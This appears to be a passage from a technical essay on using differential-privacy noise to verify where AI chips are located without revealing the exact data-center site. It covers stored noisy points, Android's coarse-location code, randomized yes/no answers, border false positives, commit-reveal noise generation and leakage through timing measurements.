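An operator can avoid this by drawing a single noisy point, storing it and answering every later question as if the data center stood there. The total privacy loss is then ε, however many regions the verifier asks about. This follows from immunity to post-processing, which *On the Anonymization of Differentially Private Location Obfuscation* (2018) uses in its proofs. Under this property, no calculation on a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the secret data again.

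In the halving search, the data center was about 300 km east and 205 km north of the country's southwest corner. Suppose the random shift is 14 km east and 9 km south, a distance of 16.6 km. The operator answers all 18 questions from the point 314 km east and 196 km north of the corner, and the verifier locates that point to within 1 km². The verifier still knows only that the site is somewhere around that point, and more questions would not help, because the operator would answer them from the same point.

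A fixed grid also limits what repeated questions can reveal, but two buildings 100 m apart on either side of a grid line always get different answers. With a stored noisy point and ε = 0.1 per km, answers can change the odds between those two buildings by only about 1%. The grid's advantage is that its answers are always true.

The error in a stored noisy point is permanent. If the operator also used that point for the country check, about 5% of sites placed at random in the invented country would have a noisy point outside it and fail every check for as long as they operated. It is better to use the true location for the country check and the noisy point only for finer questions. If the noisy point falls abroad, the program moves it to the nearest place inside the country. Andrés and colleagues use a similar last step to keep reported points within the area of interest. This adjustment is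 post-processing, so the privacy guarantee still holds between any two places inside the country.

The noisy point can be disclosed because ε already limits what it reveals about the site, but the shift must stay secret. Anyone who learns the shift can subtract it from the answers in old logs and recover the site. Losing the shift also weakens privacy, because drawing a replacement adds another ε to the total privacy loss. If an operator lost its shift and drew a new one every year, the total would be 10ε after ten years.

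### How Android blurs a phone's position

Android, Google's phone operating system, has combined a grid with stored noise for more than a decade. An app allowed to use only an approximate location gets an estimate accurate to within about 3 km², according to Android Developers' *Request location permissions*.

Pelly's *Improve coarse locations* (2012) rewrote the code that makes a phone's location coarse. The phone removes the speed, direction and altitude from the reading, since these can reveal details about the location. It then adds a random offset and moves the result to the nearest point on a grid. The grid spacing was 200 m, and the offset had a standard deviation of a quarter of that, or 50 m, in each direction. A later version, in the e Foundation's published copy of the code, has a default spacing of 2,000 m and keeps 200 m as the minimum.

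The grid does most of the hiding. The offset protects people near a grid line, because an app that sees a phone switch from one grid point to the next would otherwise know that it was on the line between them. Pelly's comments in the code explain why the offset is neither fresh each time nor constant. An app could average out fresh offsets, especially near a grid line. If the offset never changed, an app that managed to work it out could detect every later crossing very accurately. So the phone changes the offset slightly once an hour:

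new offset = √(1 − 0.03²) × old offset + 0.03 × fresh offset.

The square root keeps the typical size of the offset the same. The offset changes more slowly than it would at a steady 3% an hour, because the changes are random and partly cancel. Half of the original offset remains after about 64 days.

Even that drift is too fast for a data center. Over ten years, the drifting offset would provide about as much information as 20 independent offsets, enough to cut the error from the offset to less than a quarter of its original size. The argument against a constant offset also doesn't apply here, because a building never crosses a grid line. An operator that copied Android's method should therefore leave out the drift.

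A 2 km square contains thousands of homes in a city but may contain only one in the desert, and data centers share this problem. To address it in a newer version, Barman, in *Coarse locations based on population density*, added code that chooses the cell size according to how many people live nearby. The finest cells are about 1.1 km on a side, and those three levels coarser are about 9 km. For data centers, the equivalent would be to count candidate sites instead of residents. The code contains both the old and new methods, and Android Authority could not confirm that phones were using the new one.

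The design comes without a calculated ε. Pelly says in the comments only that it makes both attacks very hard. Still, it is a rare example of location noise used daily on a large scale, and its designer had to solve the problem of repeated reports.

### Flipping yes and no

For a yes-or-no answer, the simplest noise is to flip it at random. The operator gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise. The ratio of the two probabilities is then exactly e^ε, the most that differential privacy permits. It follows that

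share of false answers = 1/(1 + e^ε), and ε = ln((1 − share)/share).

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 sites once each, and chips from ten of them have left the country.

| ε per answer | False answers | Honest sites that fail, of 990 | Diverted sites that fail, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 470 | 5 |
| 1 | 27% | 266 | 7 |
| 2 | 12% | 118 | 9 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 6.9 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

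At ε = 1, fewer than 3% of the reported failures are real. Even with a 1% error rate, which requires an ε of about 4.6, half of them are false alarms.

Repeating the check doesn't make the method workable. If each answer has fresh noise at ε = 1, the majority of 23 answers is wrong less than 1% of the time, but the total privacy loss is ε = 23, five times that of a single equally reliable answer. If the operator instead stores each noisy answer and reuses it, repeated checks add no privacy loss, but 27% of honest sites fail every time.

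Randomly flipping answers slows a search. At ε = 1, an answer to a halving question provides only 0.16 bits on average, so narrowing the invented country to 1 km² would take at least 113 answers instead of 18. But each new question adds another ε to the total privacy loss, whereas every question can be answered from one stored noisy point with no further loss.

### What false answers mean for enforcement

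False positives in location checks are a problem even without deliberately added noise. An official who investigates one may have to send an inspector, and the operator may lose work in the meantime. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists reducing false positives as an open research problem because they could disrupt legitimate chip users.

When the question is whether a chip is still in the country, the inequality protects a smuggler as well as it protects an honest operator. Suppose a verifier starts with a 1% suspicion that chips have left the country and wants to be 99% sure before acting. The odds have to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, and the natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.2. As long as the total ε of all the answers is below 9.2, they cannot provide enough evidence together. A single answer with an ε of 9.2 would be false only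 0.01% of the time, so at that point the operator has almost no protection left.

Geo-indistinguishability does less damage, because it lets the verifier tell distant places apart. If a smuggler moves a chip 300 km beyond the border, noise with ε = 0.1 per km will hardly ever bring it back. The errors are concentrated near the border:

| Distance from a straight border | Wrong side, ε = 0.1 per km (20 km average shift) | Wrong side, ε = 0.02 per km (100 km average shift) |
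|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 24% | 44% |
| 20 km | 10% | 38% |
| 50 km | 0.7% | 24% |
| 100 km | 0.006% | 10% |

At 10 km inside the border, 24% of honest sites appear to be abroad, and at 10 km outside it, 24% of diverted chips appear to be at home. A smuggler who knew this would set up just across the border. Stronger noise makes the problem much worse, and ε = 0.02 per km would make the country check unusable in a country only 512 km wide.

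This is another reason to answer the country question exactly. The exact answer reveals which side of a fixed boundary the site is on, and the operator has to disclose that anyway. The same applies to any border later added to the export rules. Noise is better suited to questions where a wrong answer has no legal consequence, such as those for regional statistics.

### When the chips move

A stored point works because the building stays put. People don't, so most research on repeated reports concerns phones. Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati (2013), in *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces*, wanted to reuse old noisy points for someone who moves around a city. Simply reusing a point until the person had gone too far would leak information, because the switch to a new point would reveal that she had moved. They therefore make the decision itself noisy:

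1. The phone predicts that the last reported point is still good enough.
2. It tests whether the person is within a set distance of that point, after adding random noise to the set distance.
3. If the test passes, the phone reports the old point again. If it fails, the phone draws a new one.

Every test uses some ε, and every new point uses more. The average ε used per report is the amount for a test plus the share of failed tests times the amount for a new point. If a test uses 0.02 per km, a new point uses 0.1 per km and 90% of tests pass, a report uses an average of 0.03 per km, compared with 0.1 if every report needed a new point. In experiments with recorded journeys in Beijing, including taxi drivers' journeys, the method cut the average error by up to 40% or the rate of ε use by up to 64%.

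A data center that used this method for 100 reports would use at least 2 per km of privacy budget on tests alone, compared with 0.1 for a stored point. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues allow the phone to skip the test when public information makes the prediction safe, which it nearly always does for a building. They also discuss starting a new budget each day, assuming that yesterday's locations reveal little about today's. They leave open when this is justified, but it never is for a building, because its location is the same every day.

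If chips move, the simplest rule is to attach the noisy point to the building instead of the chips, so that chips arriving at a new building use that building's point. The verifier may notice the change, but a move is usually hard to hide anyway. Buildings on one campus should share a point, because two independent points for buildings 1 km apart would reduce privacy nearly as much as two reports about the same building.

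Planar noise gives little protection if the operator has only a few sites and they are far apart. At ε = 0.1 per km, one report can change the odds between two sites 200 km apart by a factor of e^20, or almost 500 million. Xiao and Xiong instead start with the probability that an observer gives each place, based on earlier reports and on how people usually move. They take the smallest set of places whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, and make those places hard to tell apart. Suppose an observer thinks that chips have gone to one of six sites, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5%, 3% and 2%. With δ = 10%, the noise has to hide the true site among the first three. If the chips went to one of the others, the program treats the nearest of the three as the true site.

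Hiding a site among distant places takes a lot of noise. Xiao and Xiong prove that the minimum error grows with the area the places span, so hiding among three sites in different corners of the country would require shifting the reported location by hundreds of kilometers. Their guarantee also covers only one moment at a time, and they leave protecting a whole series of reports to later work.

Protecting a series of locations is still an open problem. *Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations* (2017) shows that links between successive locations can make the real protection weaker than the stated ε. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, which tries to re-identify 100,000 people in Japan from their movements, adds geo-indistinguishable noise to each point but still describes protecting complete journeys as an open challenge. Other recent work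 is also about people with phones. *PrivAR* (2025) covers augmented reality, and *Protecting K-Nearest Neighbor Queries from Location Inference Attacks* (2026) covers searches for the nearest places.

### One draw for each building

All chips in a building have to use the same noisy point, and all verifiers have to get answers based on it, for the same reason that they have to share a leakage budget. If each of 10,000 chips had its own point, averaging the points would reduce the typical error from 24.5 km to 245 m.

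A shared noisy point also helps link chips to one another, because chips that give the same unusual answers to many fine questions are probably in the same building. This matters little if the verifier already knows from owner or network records which chips are together.

### Who draws the noise

On a phone, the operating system draws the offset, and an app can't ask for a new one. With AI chips, the operator has a motive to cheat by redrawing the offset until the answer suits them. If noisy answers decide the country check and a smuggler's chips are 50 km beyond the border, about one draw in 144 puts the reported point back inside the country, and a computer can try 144 draws in an instant. Even from 100 km away, it would take only about 16,000 draws.

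The verifier can't draw the noise alone either, because it could subtract the shift from the answers. The two sides can draw it together:

1. The operator chooses a long random number and sends the verifier a hash of it, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. The verifier replies with a random number of its own.
3. A program combines both numbers into a direction and a distance.

The operator has to commit to its number before it sees the verifier's, so it can't choose the shift. The verifier never learns the operator's number, so it can't calculate the shift. The operator also has to show that it used the agreed shift, either with a zero-knowledge proof or by running the program in a secure enclave.

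Restarts are the weak point, because an operator that dislikes the result could claim that the exchange failed and get another draw. The verifier should therefore insist on the same two numbers after any interruption and record one exchange per building. Answering the country question exactly also removes most of the incentive to cheat, because a favorable shift can no longer hide a diverted chip.

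### Raw delays undo the noise

Differential privacy protects only information that has had noise added to it. In a delay-based check, the landmarks measure round-trip times to the actual building before any program can add noise to the reported location. If the landmarks keep those times, a searcher can ignore the noisy answers and use the times to draw circles around the landmarks.

Those circles could be small, since Avellar and Grunewald expect trusted landmarks to stand in or near major data-center hubs. Suppose a landmark is 10 km from the building and has a direct cable to it. A round trip of 0.1 ms confines the site to a circle of 314 km². The noisy point alone places the site, with 95% probability, in an area more than 20 times as large. Lowering ε would make the published answers less accurate without enlarging the circle.

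The noise therefore has to be added before anyone outside the operator's control sees a precise measurement. An enclave could apply the stored shift before the verifier sees anything, but it can't stop the landmark hosts from timing the messages. Only padded replies would also hide the distance from the hosts.
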